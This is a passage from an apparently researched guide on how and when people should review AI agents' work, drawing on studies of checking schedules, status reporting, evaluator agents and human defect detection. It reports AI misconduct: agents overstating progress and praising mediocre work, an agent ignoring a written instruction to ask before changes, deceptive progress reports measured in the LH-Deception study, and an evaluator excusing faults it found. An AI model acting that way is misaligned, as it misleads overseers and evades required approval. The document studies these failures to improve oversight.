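In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) built a more detailed model from watching people supervise agents. Eight participants each used commercial agents for five tasks, including booking travel and editing an image. They first checked whether the final result was right. If it wasn't, they usually read the history from the beginning until they found the first wrong step. Then they told the agent how to fix it and waited while it redid the rest. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end.

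The model estimates the time for each of these activities and gives every step its own chance of success. It plans the checks by working backwards from the last step. At each step, it compares every possible place for the next check and keeps the one with the lowest expected time. If each step succeeds 91% of the time, four steps in a row all succeed 69% of the time, and twelve in a row only 32%.

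The best schedule therefore depends heavily on how reliable the agent is. In a simulated image edit with 16 steps, the model placed a check after nearly every step when steps succeeded 70% of the time or less. At 99%, it placed a single check at the end. When some steps were less reliable than others, it clustered the checks around those steps. Anthropic has similarly changed its app-building system so that the evaluator reviews once at the end of a run instead of after every sprint (a short block of work).

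Zhou and colleagues then had 48 people supervise a simulated agent as it filled a shopping cart, edited an image and played a cooking game. Each person did every kind of task both with the model's schedule of checks and with a single check at the end. The scheduled checks cut the average time by 13.5%, from 265 seconds to 229, and 39 of the 48 participants preferred them. Image editing, the task closest to design, improved least, by 7.5%.

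The extra checks helped mainly when the error came early, cutting the time taken by about 29%. They cut it by about 2% when the error came in the middle and increased it by 4.5% when the error came late. Each check also took 38% less time because people only had to think about the latest steps.

The experiment probably overstates the benefit of the extra checks, because six of each person's seven trials contained a planted error. At the reliability Zhou and colleagues assumed, about a third of runs would have no error, and checking those more often would only take time. The trials also lasted about four minutes and had right answers. Even in the first study, some errors were hard to judge, and a designer faces that kind of question at almost every review. For example, an agent booking a hotel sometimes chose one that cost slightly more but had better transport links, and participants in two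 hotel trials failed to identify an error.

### What developers want and what OpenAI's researchers do

In *Hedwig*, Shukla, Feng and Wang (2026) surveyed 21 software engineers who use coding agents, nearly all with at least eight years' programming experience. Eleven preferred the agent to check in at key milestones, and two wanted to hear from it only when something risky or unexpected happened. Twelve of the 21 also worried about losing their understanding of the codebase. Neither model includes this drawback of late review. A supervisor who first sees a website after ten hours has to learn how it works before judging it. The survey was small and covered only coding.

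OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an analysis of how the company's researchers use coding agents, also provides some evidence of what people do when the work is their own. Over the preceding six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. The hours are estimates of how long the work would take a human, as in METR's time horizons. An AI classifier sorted the tasks, and OpenAI excluded those with uncertain outcomes. The figure doesn't separate planned reviews from interventions made because a researcher happened to notice trouble. Still, it suggests that researchers often step in before the end of tasks this long, even ones that turn out well.

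Supervisors have less and less attention to give each agent. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour, and a growing share of researchers were running four or more agents at once. Someone running that many agents can't review each one every two hours, so it makes sense for some reviews to depend on what the agent is about to do.

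Shukla and colleagues built Hedwig, a coding agent that varies how closely a developer reviews its actions. The developer can set hard rules, such as never editing a certain folder, which the software enforces whatever the AI model decides. For everything else, Hedwig scores each proposed action using features such as the size of the change, its effect on security and how often the developer has refused similar ones. In a demonstration, actions scoring above 0.90 went ahead silently, those between 0.20 and 0.90 went ahead with a note for later inspection, and those scoring lower waited for the developer. The AI model can also stop to ask the developer when it is unsure or has to choose between two designs.

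In a small test with 11 file changes, an AI judge decided that a cautious developer would want to approve four of them. Hedwig stopped for all four and for two others. Claude Code was told in writing to ask before such changes, but it asked about only two of the four. The judge decided that a more permissive developer didn't need to see any changes, but Hedwig still stopped four times, while Claude Code didn't stop at all.

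The developers in this test were invented, and Shukla and colleagues ran each condition only once. Still, the test shows that an agent can ignore a plain instruction to ask first. A museum that wants to approve the site before it goes live should therefore withhold the password to the live server rather than rely on an instruction in the brief.

### When an early verdict discourages exploration

Companies that back uncertain projects have long used planned reviews. In a stage-gate process, common in product development, managers review a project at a "gate" after each stage and decide whether to continue, change or cancel it. Venture capitalists often invest in rounds and decide before each one whether the firm deserves more money. In *Flexibility Versus Agency*, Roth (2018) models the trade-off in how much money to raise at the start. Raising more makes the project cheaper to carry out,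 but investors have more at stake if the founders' interests differ from theirs, and they lose the chance to wait and see.

Gompers (1995), in *Optimal Investment, Monitoring, and the Staging of Venture Capital*, studied a random sample of 794 firms and found that investors monitored more frequently in industries with fewer tangible assets and more research spending. This makes sense because an outsider can value a factory more easily than an unfinished idea. By the same reasoning, an agent's creative work may need more frequent reviews than its technical work. But these data only record what investors chose to do, so they don't show that closer monitoring made the firms more inventive, and an experiment gives some reason to doubt that it would.

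In *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?* (Ederer and Manso, 2013), people ran a computerised lemonade stand for 20 rounds. A letter from the previous manager described a recipe and a price that worked well in the business district. The best location was outside the school, but selling there profitably required a very different recipe and price. People could either fine-tune the previous manager's strategy or risk some poor rounds looking for a better one.

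Forty percent of the people who earned half the profits from all 20 rounds finished at the school, compared with 60% of those on a fixed wage. The share was highest, at 80%, among people who earned half the profits from only the last ten rounds. Failing early didn't reduce their pay, and they had a reason to learn from it. They also kept more careful records than the people on a fixed wage.

Ederer and Manso then added a halfway review to this last contract, which ended the experiment for anyone whose profits from the first ten rounds fell below a set amount. Only 45% of those who passed the review finished at the school. In the first ten rounds, people tried other locations 82% of the time without the review and 47% of the time with it. When those who failed received a payment, the share finishing at the school rose to 65%. But the payment's benefit was no longer statistically significant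 when Ederer and Manso counted everyone's location at the halfway point, including the people who then had to stop.

Ederer and Manso deliberately set a pass mark that people could reach by staying in the business district, and they note that the harm to exploration depends on this. A supervisor can easily do the same by accident. If passing the first review requires a home page that already looks professional, a conventional template passes and an unfinished map of the coast may fail. The people in the experiment had money to lose, and the more risk-averse among them were less likely to find the best location when there was a halfway review. An agent has no wages at stake, so the experiment can't show how far such a review would push it towards the template.

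*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) provides similar evidence from working scientists. It compared scientists supported by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute with similarly accomplished ones funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The NIH grants had short review cycles, deliverables fixed in advance and little tolerance for failure at renewal. The Howard Hughes scientists produced high-impact papers at a much higher rate, and their research moved in newer directions.

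The two programmes differ in many ways, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of review timing. *‘Science by consensus’ impedes scientific creativity and progress* quotes Azoulay and colleagues' conclusion, which credits the institute with also giving its scientists "rich feedback". This fits the lemonade experiment, where telling people each round what customers thought didn't stop them from exploring, but the threat of ending the experiment did. A supervisor can comment on a draft early without deciding yet whether to keep it.

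More freedom also makes the results less predictable. *Funding mechanisms as incentive systems* notes that the Howard Hughes scientists had a wider spread of outcomes. A foundation that supports hundreds of scientists can accept some disappointments for the sake of a few breakthroughs, but a museum paying for one website has much less reason to take that risk, unless it can see several drafts before it commits to one.

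In *Parallel Prototyping Leads to Better Design Results*, Dow and colleagues (2010) tested when to give feedback to novice designers making web advertisements. One group received criticism after each draft, and the other made several drafts before receiving any. The second group's drafts were more varied, and its final advertisements attracted more clicks and higher ratings from experts. Feedback on several drafts lets designers compare ideas instead of only repairing one draft. The study tested people, but making several drafts before review also suits agents well, because three rough pages take an agent little more work than one.

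Comparing alternatives can also reduce supervision. Ouchi describes a purchasing department where 22 people bought about 100,000 different items a year. They managed this partly because they could compare suppliers' quotes instead of investigating how efficiently each supplier worked.

A reviewer still has to interpret a disappointing draft. Gross and Bergstrom (2024), in *Rationalizing risk aversion in science*, point out that a project may fail because the scientist took a risk or because they didn't try very hard. If funders can't tell which, incentives for effort also discourage risk. An agent's supervisor is better placed, because the trajectory records what the agent did. The agent might have produced a strange home page after studying the collection for an hour, or without opening a single photograph. An early reviewer can treat those cases differently, even if the pages look equally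 unpromising.

### A schedule for the museum

The evidence for early checks is mostly about errors, such as a wrong date or a misread instruction, while the evidence against early verdicts is about choices among approaches whose value nobody yet knows. The supervisor can therefore look for misunderstandings from the start but wait to judge style.

Suppose the agent needs about ten hours to build the site. The supervisor checks its plan against the five criteria within the first half hour. If the agent plans to sell tickets through a company the museum no longer uses, the supervisor can correct that with one sentence. Correcting it at hour nine might mean rebuilding the ticket pages.

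During the next hour and a half, the agent makes three rough home pages that differ in more than colour. The supervisor corrects facts along the way but doesn't reject any of the designs. At hour two, the staff see all three together and choose one to develop, or parts of two. Perhaps an hour of work goes into pages the museum won't use, but the staff can compare different designs before the other eight hours of work depend on their choice.

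After that, reviews can follow milestones, first the token file with one complete page, then the ticket pages and then the collection. With the invented figures from the earlier model, a gap of two to four hours between reviews is reasonable if the reviewer is good at catching faults, and a shorter one if not. The spacing doesn't have to be regular. In *Replication of “Procrastination, Deadlines, And Performance”*, Hyndman and Bisin (2025) found no special advantage in evenly spaced deadlines when they repeated an experiment that had suggested one.

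Between milestones, software can test the site's links and text contrast. It can also alert the supervisor if the same test fails three times or if the agent has used half its budget without producing a working ticket page. A final review takes place before the site goes live, no matter how well the earlier ones went.

The supervisor can also adjust the schedule during the run. Zhou and colleagues suggest starting with an estimate of how reliable the agent is at each kind of step and updating it after every success or failure. For example, the supervisor might begin as if the agent had already copied nine out of ten captions correctly. If the agent then copies the next ten correctly, the estimate rises from 90% to 95% (19 out of 20), and the supervisor can check captions less often. Those ten captions are no evidence about the agent's taste, however, so the supervisor should keep reviewing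 the design as often as before.

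## Judging unfinished work and progress reports

Four hours into building the museum's website, the agent reports that the ticket pages are finished and tested. The supervisor can accept this and let the agent start on the collection, or open the ticket page on a phone and try to buy a ticket. Reading the report takes a minute and trying the page takes perhaps ten, so a supervisor with several agents will be tempted to rely on the reports.

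*A Framework for Assessing the Reliability of Software Project Status Reports* (2015) distinguishes two ways a report can be wrong: error, where the person reporting misjudges the state of the project, and bias, where they make it look better than they believe it is. An agent might report in error that the ticket page works because it never opened the page in a browser. The supervisor can find the fault by trying the page, without working out whether the report was wrong through error or bias.

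### How people report on troubled projects

The US government opened HealthCare.gov, its health insurance website, on October 1, 2013, and for weeks people struggled to use it. Some lawmakers later said that Congress had heard as late as September that the project was on track. An outside consulting firm had warned of many of the problems in late March. *The Pitfalls of Project Status Reporting* (2014) opens with this case and draws on 14 studies of how people report on software projects. Employees were less likely to report a problem if they felt responsible for it or believed there was still time to fix it. The second reason is a particular problem for mid-project reviews, because at that stage there is nearly always time left.

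Snow, Keil and Wallace (2007), in *The effects of optimistic and pessimistic biasing on software project status reporting*, estimated that managers of high-risk projects slant 60% of their reports, and make things look too good twice as often as too bad. *The Pitfalls of Project Status Reporting* presents the 60% as a finding from the records of 56 project managers. But Keil, Smith and colleagues (2014), in *The Dynamics of IT Project Status Reporting*, explain that it came from a simulation model that drew on those 56 managers and the opinions of a few risk experts. The researchers did not get the figure by checking reports against the real state of the projects.

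Keil and colleagues interviewed 95 people, some more than once, about nine computing projects in one US state. A state board audited all nine, and when the study began it rated eight "green", meaning routine. The researchers found misreporting in all but one project. They chose the projects for variety, not at random, so the study doesn't give a general rate of misreporting.

Few of the managers in these cases told an outright lie. On one project, managers reported unfinished work as complete and moved the remaining work, about 31 days' worth, into later phases that were too small for the board to oversee. On another, the monthly reports included training figures that showed the deadline was impossible, but nobody marked this as a risk. On a third, releases arrived on the promised dates but with far fewer functions than planned. People on that project believed the auditors checked only that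 something had arrived.

A supervisor who looks at artifacts can make the same mistake as those auditors. A page that loads, or a file with "final" in its name, shows only that the agent delivered something. The supervisor has to use the page or file for its purpose and compare it with the criteria.

In several of the nine projects, closer auditing made the reports worse. Managers who thought the scrutiny unfair or useless became more evasive, and the auditors responded with more scrutiny. However, *Biased project status reports* (Anandasivam and Premm, 2009), a survey of 91 professionals, found more bias in projects that lacked controls. The spiral of evasion and scrutiny is unlikely to occur with an agent, as is the alienation that Ouchi expected from close monitoring. In the one honest project, the staff had met the auditors and agreed on what the reports should contain. A supervisor can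 also do this with an agent before work starts.

### How agents overstate their progress

Anthropic reports that agents asked to evaluate their own work tend to praise it confidently, even when a person can see that it is mediocre. The problem is worst in design, where no test can show that the praise is wrong. Some models also start wrapping up early when they think they are nearing the limit on how much text they can handle at once. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did this often enough that Anthropic had to restart it with a clean memory and a written handover, while Claude Opus 4.5 largely stopped doing it. When a model with this habit reports that a site is finished, it may be doing so more because the run has been long than because the site is complete.

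*LH-Deception* (Xu, Zhang et al., 2025) studied progress reports in a simulated consulting project. One AI model, the performer, worked through 14 linked tasks for a start-up, from estimating the market to planning the launch. A second model, the supervisor, commented on each attempt, allowed up to three attempts per task and kept a running score of its trust in the performer. The simulation introduced difficulties at random, such as missing survey data or investors who would withdraw $500,000 unless a report arrived within two weeks. After each run, a third model read the whole record and marked which exchanges were deceptive.

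Xu and colleagues tested 11 models in 20 runs each. The auditor marked 21% of exchanges as deceptive for Claude Sonnet 4, the lowest rate, and 79% for an early 2025 version of DeepSeek V3, the highest. Most of the deception was made-up information, while omissions and evasive answers were less common. In one case the supervisor repeatedly told Gemini 2.5 Pro to give the round number when it cited a document. The model kept leaving it out, then claimed to have "internalized the requirements" for tracing its sources, which anyone could have seen was false by looking at the citations.

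These rates don't measure how often agents mislead people in ordinary work, because Xu and colleagues designed the difficulties to tempt the performer. All 11 models also date from 2024 or 2025. The auditor was an AI model too, and although it could often see that a claim was false, it had to infer whether the performer meant to deceive. Models with higher deception rates earned less trust from the supervisor. The supervisor may have noticed the deception, but poor work could also have lowered its trust and given the performer more to hide.

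The auditor found 7.1% more deceptive exchanges when it could read the whole record than when it judged each response to a difficulty by itself. Some of the extra cases were omissions or misstatements that came several exchanges after the event that prompted them. This modest gain suggests that a supervisor who checks each report as it arrives can catch most of what an auditor with the whole record would catch.

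Suppose an agent has worked on 100 pages, and 50 of them function properly (the numbers here are invented). The agent reports those 50 as finished, along with 20 of the broken ones. So 20 of the 70 pages it reports as finished are broken, but all 30 of its reports of unfinished pages are correct. If an agent's mistakes are all optimistic, the supervisor can act on its reports of unfinished work without checking them first, and spend the inspection time on work it reports as finished.

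Even an accurate report that the work is finished is weak evidence of its quality. All 23 runs in the Crayotter evaluation finished, but people gave the films middling ratings.

### Anthropic's experiment with a separate evaluator

In March 2026 Anthropic described how one of its engineers had divided this work between two agents. A generator built web pages, and an evaluator inspected and criticised them. The evaluator was also a language model and tended to judge AI-made work generously too, but the engineer found it far easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make the generator critical of its own work.

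Both agents received the same four criteria.

| Criterion | What the evaluator looks for |
|---|---|
| Design quality | Colours, type, layout and images form a coherent whole with its own mood and identity. |
| Originality | The design shows deliberate choices. Unmodified stock components fail, as do familiar AI patterns such as purple gradients over white cards. |
| Craft | The headings have a clear order, the spacing is consistent, the colours go together and the contrast is sufficient. |
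| Functionality | Users can tell what the page does, find the main actions and complete tasks without guessing. |

The engineer gave more weight to design quality and originality because Claude already did well on the other two criteria. To calibrate the evaluator, the engineer showed it examples with detailed score breakdowns. This brought its judgements closer to the engineer's own and made its scores drift less between rounds.

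The evaluator used Playwright, a tool that lets software control a web browser, to navigate the live page and take screenshots before it scored each criterion and wrote a critique. The generator then either refined the design or switched to a completely different look, depending on how the scores were changing. Each design went through 5 to 15 rounds. Because the evaluator spent time using every version, a full run could take four hours.

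Scores generally rose and then levelled off with room for improvement left. However, even the first drafts, made before the generator had received any criticism, were noticeably better than pages the model made without the criteria. The criteria alone therefore explain some of the improvement, and the experiment doesn't show how much the critiques added. A line in the criteria saying that the best designs are "museum quality" also had the side effect of pushing the pages towards one particular look. This is slight evidence for the earlier worry that agents working towards the same list will produce similar designs.

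#### Agreeing on what "done" means

The engineer next applied the method to whole applications. A planner expanded a request of one to four sentences into a full specification, and the generator built one feature at a time in sprints. Before each sprint, the generator proposed what it would build and how the evaluator could verify it, and the two exchanged files until they agreed on a contract. For a retro video game maker, the contract for the third sprint had 27 criteria, all about the level editor.

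After each sprint, the evaluator clicked through the running program as a user would and checked the database and other parts that users don't see. It scored product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. If any score fell below a set minimum, the sprint failed and the generator received a detailed list of faults.

For comparison, the engineer gave the same request to a single agent. The game looked about right at first, but its characters didn't respond to the controls. The fault was in the code that connected the characters to the game, and it wasn't visible on the screen. The three agents' version cost more than 20 times as much and was playable, though one level had a wall too large to jump. The planner had also turned the request into 16 features over ten sprints, a much more ambitious program than the single agent attempted, so the difference wasn't all due to the evaluator.

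#### When the evaluator excused the faults it found

The evaluator didn't work this well at first. In early runs it found real faults, then decided they weren't serious and approved the work. It also tested superficially and missed subtler bugs. The engineer read its logs, looked for places where its judgement differed from their own, and changed its instructions to correct them. The grading seemed reasonable only after several rounds of this.

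On the museum project, for example, an evaluator might note in its log that keyboard users can't reach the calendar on the ticket page, and add that most visitors use a touchscreen. The supervisor could then add a rule that a page fails if it misses any criterion, however few visitors the fault affects. A supervisor who saw only the verdict would miss the excuse, so anyone who delegates the inspection has to read some of the evaluator's reasoning too.

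Even after the corrections, the evaluator overlooked small layout problems, awkward interactions and bugs in features buried deep in the program.

#### Why the check moved to the end

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the engineer removed parts of the system one at a time to see which were still necessary. The new model could build coherently for more than two hours, so the engineer removed the sprints and the evaluator's check after each one. They kept the planner because the generator attempted less without it. The evaluator now inspected the program only after the generator had finished building.

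The engineer tested this version by asking it for a browser-based music production program. The run took about four hours and cost $124. The generator had tested its work before handing it over, but the evaluator found that several central features appeared on screen but didn't work. For instance, users couldn't drag clips along the timeline, and there were no controls for the instruments. In a second round of feedback, the evaluator reported that the record button switched on and off without capturing any sound. The evaluator was less helpful on musical taste, because Claude can't hear.

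The engineer concluded that an evaluator is worth its cost when a task is beyond what the current model does reliably alone. Opus 4.6 is no longer the current model, so tasks that needed an evaluator with it may not need one now. To find out, a supervisor could keep the evaluator running for a few projects and count how many of its findings led to changes.

The experiment's main weakness is that one engineer judged only a few runs. That engineer also wrote the criteria and adjusted the evaluator to match their own taste, so the experiment can't show that other people would agree with the judgments. The write-up describes in detail how to build such a system, but offers only anecdotal evidence of how much it helps.

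### Does a good draft lead to good finished work?

A review halfway through a run is useful only if the unfinished work helps predict how the finished work will turn out. The engineer's experience suggests that it does, but not reliably. Later versions tended to be better as a whole, yet the engineer regularly preferred one from the middle of a run to the last. The designs tended to become more complicated as the generator responded to criticism, which might explain some of this preference.

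In one run, the engineer asked for a website for a Dutch art museum. By the ninth round the generator had produced a polished, dark-themed page, much as the engineer had expected. In the tenth it discarded that page and built a three-dimensional room with a chequered floor, pictures on the walls and doorways to other galleries. A supervisor could not have predicted the tenth version from the first nine, and one who stopped at a satisfactory ninth would never have seen it.

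This was a single run that the engineer picked out as notable, and nobody reports how often such late changes make a design worse. The engineer admired the room as a creative leap, but that doesn't show that visitors could use it. The maritime museum's brief requires that a first-time visitor be able to find the opening hours within 30 seconds, and a site that people navigate by walking through doorways might well fail that test.

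A draft is probably a better guide to the finished work if the agent keeps refining the same design, because most of the layout and structure will survive, along with their faults. It is a poor guide if the agent starts again. Some parts of a draft are also better evidence than others. For example, one complete ticket page is more useful than ten half-built pages, even if those took more work, because it shows how the agent handles type, spacing, forms and error messages together.

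#### Keeping and comparing versions

Since the last version may not be the best, the agent should save each version in a form that someone can open and use. A screenshot of the fourth version isn't enough if the museum later wants that version back.

The version with the highest score may not be the best one to deliver, because scores are partly luck. Suppose an agent makes ten equally good versions, and the evaluator's scores vary at random around their true quality with a standard deviation of 5 points. The highest score will be about 7.7 points too high on average, though that version is no better than the others. The supervisor can use the scores to pick three or four candidates, then ask the staff to compare them side by side without seeing the scores or the order in which the agent made them.

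The same comparison can test how well early reviews predict the result. If the staff's ranking of the finished sites from several projects resembles the ranking of those sites' drafts at hour two, the supervisor has a reason to trust verdicts made that early. If the rankings are unrelated, the supervisor should limit early reviews to facts and misunderstandings.

#### Telling unfinished work from work going the wrong way

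A reviewer who finds a problem in work in progress can ask whether it would disappear if the agent carried out the rest of its plan. If so, the work is only unfinished. On a website, for example, the agent will later replace a grey box with a photograph, so marking the box as a fault wastes time. If the plan would leave the problem in place or build on it, the agent is going in the wrong direction. A menu that hides the opening hours may already be complete, and it will be harder to change once the agent adds more pages.

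Unfinished work is harder to judge when it looks finished, like a record button that captures no sound. The agent can help by listing which parts are complete, which are placeholders and which it hasn't started. *JarvisHub* (JarvisX Team, 2026) describes an open system for creative agents that tracks progress in the workspace. The system stores each image, draft or page as an item on a shared canvas, with a status that separates completed or selected items from those that are planned, running, failed or unverified. The supervisor should still try some of the parts marked as complete, since the agent's list is another progress report.

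### What to do after a review

JarvisHub's agent can respond to feedback by continuing from an accepted item, repairing a failed one, asking the user to clarify, or stopping when it has too little evidence to go on. The generator in Anthropic's experiment could also change direction altogether. A supervisor can therefore choose among these five options.

| Decision | Evidence that supports it | Example from the maritime museum |
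|---|---|---|
| Continue | Completed parts meet their criteria, and the agent's plan covers the remaining gaps. | A visitor can buy a ticket, and the empty collection pages are next on the plan. |
| Repair locally | The reviewer can trace the fault to one artifact, and little else depends on it. | One photograph has the wrong caption. |
| Ask the client | The criteria don't settle the question, or two of them conflict. | The large photograph that staff love pushes the opening hours off a phone's first screen. |
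| Change direction | A completed part fails for a reason that repairs haven't removed, and an alternative does better side by side. | Visitors still can't find the hours on a map-based home page after two rounds of changes, but find them easily on a rough version of the timeline. |
| Stop | No available approach can meet an essential criterion, or the remaining work costs more than it is worth. | The museum learns that it doesn't have the right to publish most of the photographs. |

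A finished page rarely provides all of this evidence. A supervisor can see from the page that a caption is wrong, but needs a record of the work to tell whether the agent copied the wrong line or received the wrong document. The agent can fix a copying error itself, but if it received the wrong document, the supervisor has to ask the museum.

JarvisHub records the user's request, each action, the state of the canvas before and after it, what the tool returned, any feedback and the decision that followed. It also links items to show which reference an image came from and which version replaced which. A reviewer can use this record to see whether the agent ignored a reference, lost a choice the client had already accepted, overwrote a useful alternative or redid everything when a small repair would have been enough. If the agent has overwritten the home page that the staff chose, for instance,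 the best repair is to restore it from the record, because a redesign could produce something the staff like less.

The links also help a supervisor estimate how much work a repair will take. Crayotter tracks which editing tasks depend on which materials, so if one clip changes, it marks only the dependent tasks as out of date and reuses the rest. Yan and colleagues report that its records helped locate damaged stretches of source video, missing events, vertical footage that didn't belong and weak continuity between shots. A viewer might call a film "disjointed" because footage is missing or because two shots don't fit together. Missing footage calls for a search or a question to the client, whereas the mismatched shots may only need a different cut.

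There is little evidence yet on how much such records help a supervisor. JarvisHub's tests were demonstrations (a short drama, a photography website and a set of lecture slides) and didn't measure whether the traces improved anyone's decisions. The Crayotter evaluation didn't measure this either, as it rated the system's finished films against those of three others. JarvisHub's developers also caution that an action can be fully recorded and still not be sensible. A trace can prove that the agent compared three photographs before choosing the lifeboat, but the museum still has to decide whether that was the right choice.

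### Who should decide to give up on a direction

At hour six, the supervisor has to decide whether to abandon the map that the staff chose at hour two. The decision should depend on the quality that the map and the timeline would each reach and the time each still needs, not on the hours already spent, which are gone either way. If fixing the map would take five more hours and developing the timeline would take four, the timeline is the quicker choice, even though six hours of work went into the map.

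Psychologists have long suspected that people find it hard to judge unfinished work. In a 1976 experiment, Barry Staw asked business students to play an executive who had to give $10 million in research funding to one of a company's two divisions. The students then read how both divisions had done over the next five years and split another $20 million between them. When the division funded first had done badly, students gave it 64.8% of the new money on average, compared with 46.0% when it had done well. *Escalation Bias* (Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek, 1993) reports these figures and adds that this tendency, which researchers call escalation of commitment, was stronger among students who had made the first choice themselves.

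Later studies have had mixed results. Many found the same tendency, including one on personnel decisions, but Armstrong and colleagues found little sign of it in seven similar comparisons, which involved 365 people and decisions about advertising and product design. On average, people reinvested 54.1% after bad results and about 55% after good ones. In both product design comparisons, they reinvested less after bad results. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, used Staw's original scenario, also with 365 people, and found that participants put more money into the more promising division. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) found partial support for Staw's result. Armstrong and colleagues also point out that Staw's students had too little information to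 know which division was the better investment, so giving more to the struggling one wasn't necessarily a mistake.

A supervisor should therefore treat continued investment in a failing project as a possibility, not the rule. There is also some evidence of a narrower problem, that people may interpret new information in favour of their own earlier choices. Schultze (2012) found this bias in two experiments, and it partly explained why people responsible for the first decision were more likely to reinvest. The obvious remedy is to have someone else make the later decision. Dunegan, Barton and Duchon found conditional support for this at a working organisation in *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions*.

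That remedy takes very little effort on a project of this size. At hour six, the museum could show the map and the rough timeline to a staff member who wasn't there when the others chose the map. It could tell that person how many hours each design still needs, but not how many the agent has already spent.

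## How well people catch faults in agents' work

Reviewers can miss faults even when they have no earlier choice to defend, and most projects depend on people to catch them. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed agent systems in which 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate the work. The clearest evidence on how often people miss faults comes from programming, because researchers can plant a defect in code and check whether a reviewer finds it.

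### An experiment with planted defects

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people with at least basic Python skills supervise a coding agent through six short tasks, such as merging timetable slots or adding up members' charges. The agent wrote one function per task. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. Before handing over each function, they had to get it to pass automatic checks, which they knew covered only basic functionality.

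The agent's code was correct in two of the six tasks. In two others it failed the checks, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the remaining two it contained a silent defect, meaning the code was wrong but passed the checks.

Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. For 34 of the 43 defects they missed, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They fixed nine of twelve defects on the easiest task and one of twelve on the hardest, but average confidence stayed between 3.8 and 4.5 on every task. The hardest defect was in the timetable function, which was supposed to merge overlapping classes in the same room but also merged a class ending at eleven with one starting at eleven. A test with two back-to-back classes would have revealed this.

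Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair, so this doesn't show that slower reviewers catch more. Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were a better sign of whether they had caught a defect than their confidence was. Sixteen people caught one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough (out of 5) on the one they caught. However, they gave these ratings afterwards, and finding a fault may make people feel thorough.

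Knowing the subject seemed to help. Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. That is a reason to choose a film's reviewer for their knowledge of editing rather than their experience with agents.

### Where the checking failed

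In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did some checking of the code beyond what the task required. They examined a risk specific to the task in 40 cases, produced evidence that exposed the defect in 35, and recognised the defect in 30. They repaired it in 26 of those 30 cases and in two others by other means. The defect remained in the other 43 cases.

| What went wrong | Missed defects |
|---|---|
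| The participant did only the required checks | 6 |
| The participant added only generic checks | 23 |
| The participant examined a real risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| The evidence exposed the defect, but the participant didn't recognise it | 5 |
| The participant recognised the defect but didn't repair it | 4 |

A diagnostic check can expose a fault that a generic check misses. In one task, the agent had to add up each member's approved charges, subtract refunds and ignore cancelled charges, but its code ignored refunds too. Running the supplied example again, or asking the agent to "check" its work, wouldn't necessarily reveal this. A more thoughtful test with a cancelled charge would also miss it, because the code handled those correctly. A test in which a member pays $40 and gets a $40 refund would expose the fault, because the total should be zero and the code gives $40.

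Participants fixed 10 of 36 silent defects in the first half of the experiment and 18 of 35 in the second half, after seeing how their first three solutions had done. They added extra checks about as often in both halves (92% and then 91% of cases), but recognised the defect more often in the second (31% and then 54%). Practice could explain some of this improvement, as could discovering that the tasks contained traps.

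A larger experiment, reported in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026), also found that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. It tested 86 programmers on AI-written assertions, which are lines of code stating what must be true of a program's result. The programmers judged 74% of the correct assertions accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases. Adding an explanation in plain English didn't help overall. With inaccurate or incomplete explanations, people were less accurate than with good ones and more confident than with none.

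### How long a visible failure keeps people alert

In interviews before the main experiment, one person told Dissanayake and colleagues that an AI had once cited an article that didn't exist, and that this "snapped me out of it". The experiment suggests that such alertness may fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between.

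Those 11 cases came from only six people, and the tasks in the two groups weren't the same. Overall, participants did no better on silent defects that came after a visible failure (40%) than on those that came before one (39%). Dissanayake and colleagues call the finding suggestive, and a supervisor can't use it to estimate how many hours of extra care to expect. It is still a reason to write checks down in advance, because a reviewer may relax after one good result.

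### What developers inspect and which habits they form

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. To review the code, 63% compared it with the requirements, 56% looked at a line-by-line display of the changes, and 38% relied on automated tests. Of the developers surveyed, 51% found it hard to spot problems in code that looked plausible.

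Many survey respondents paid less attention to what the agent did along the way, such as running commands or opening sensitive files, than to the code it produced. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely. Only 20% of all respondents logged or audited actions. The same gap could matter in creative work, since nobody can tell from watching a film whether an agent uploaded footage of students to an outside service to remove background noise.

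Interviews give a better idea of why people check as they do. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in the summer of 2025. The developers put much of their effort into setting limits and planning with the agent before it started. They rarely watched it work, probably because they gave it small tasks that it finished quickly. Afterwards they took shortcuts by assuming that the agent had followed its plan, treating passing tests as proof that the code was right, skimming its work, and trusting it most on subjects they knew least about. One developer, who had shipped a feature in a programming language they had only just started using, said of the code, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit."

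Some developers had more promising habits. For *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 developers supervise agents on their own projects for about 40 minutes, then asked them to draw how they work. When the agent finished, the developers read the changes, ran tests and tried the new feature themselves. One was looking for "the gap between my intent and the result". Park and colleagues also analysed 102 Reddit discussions. One developer there had agents run separate reviews for security, missing tests and unnecessary complexity, because a single review of everything "tends to produce generic advice". Another kept a file of every mistake the agent made, to help the agent avoid repeating them.

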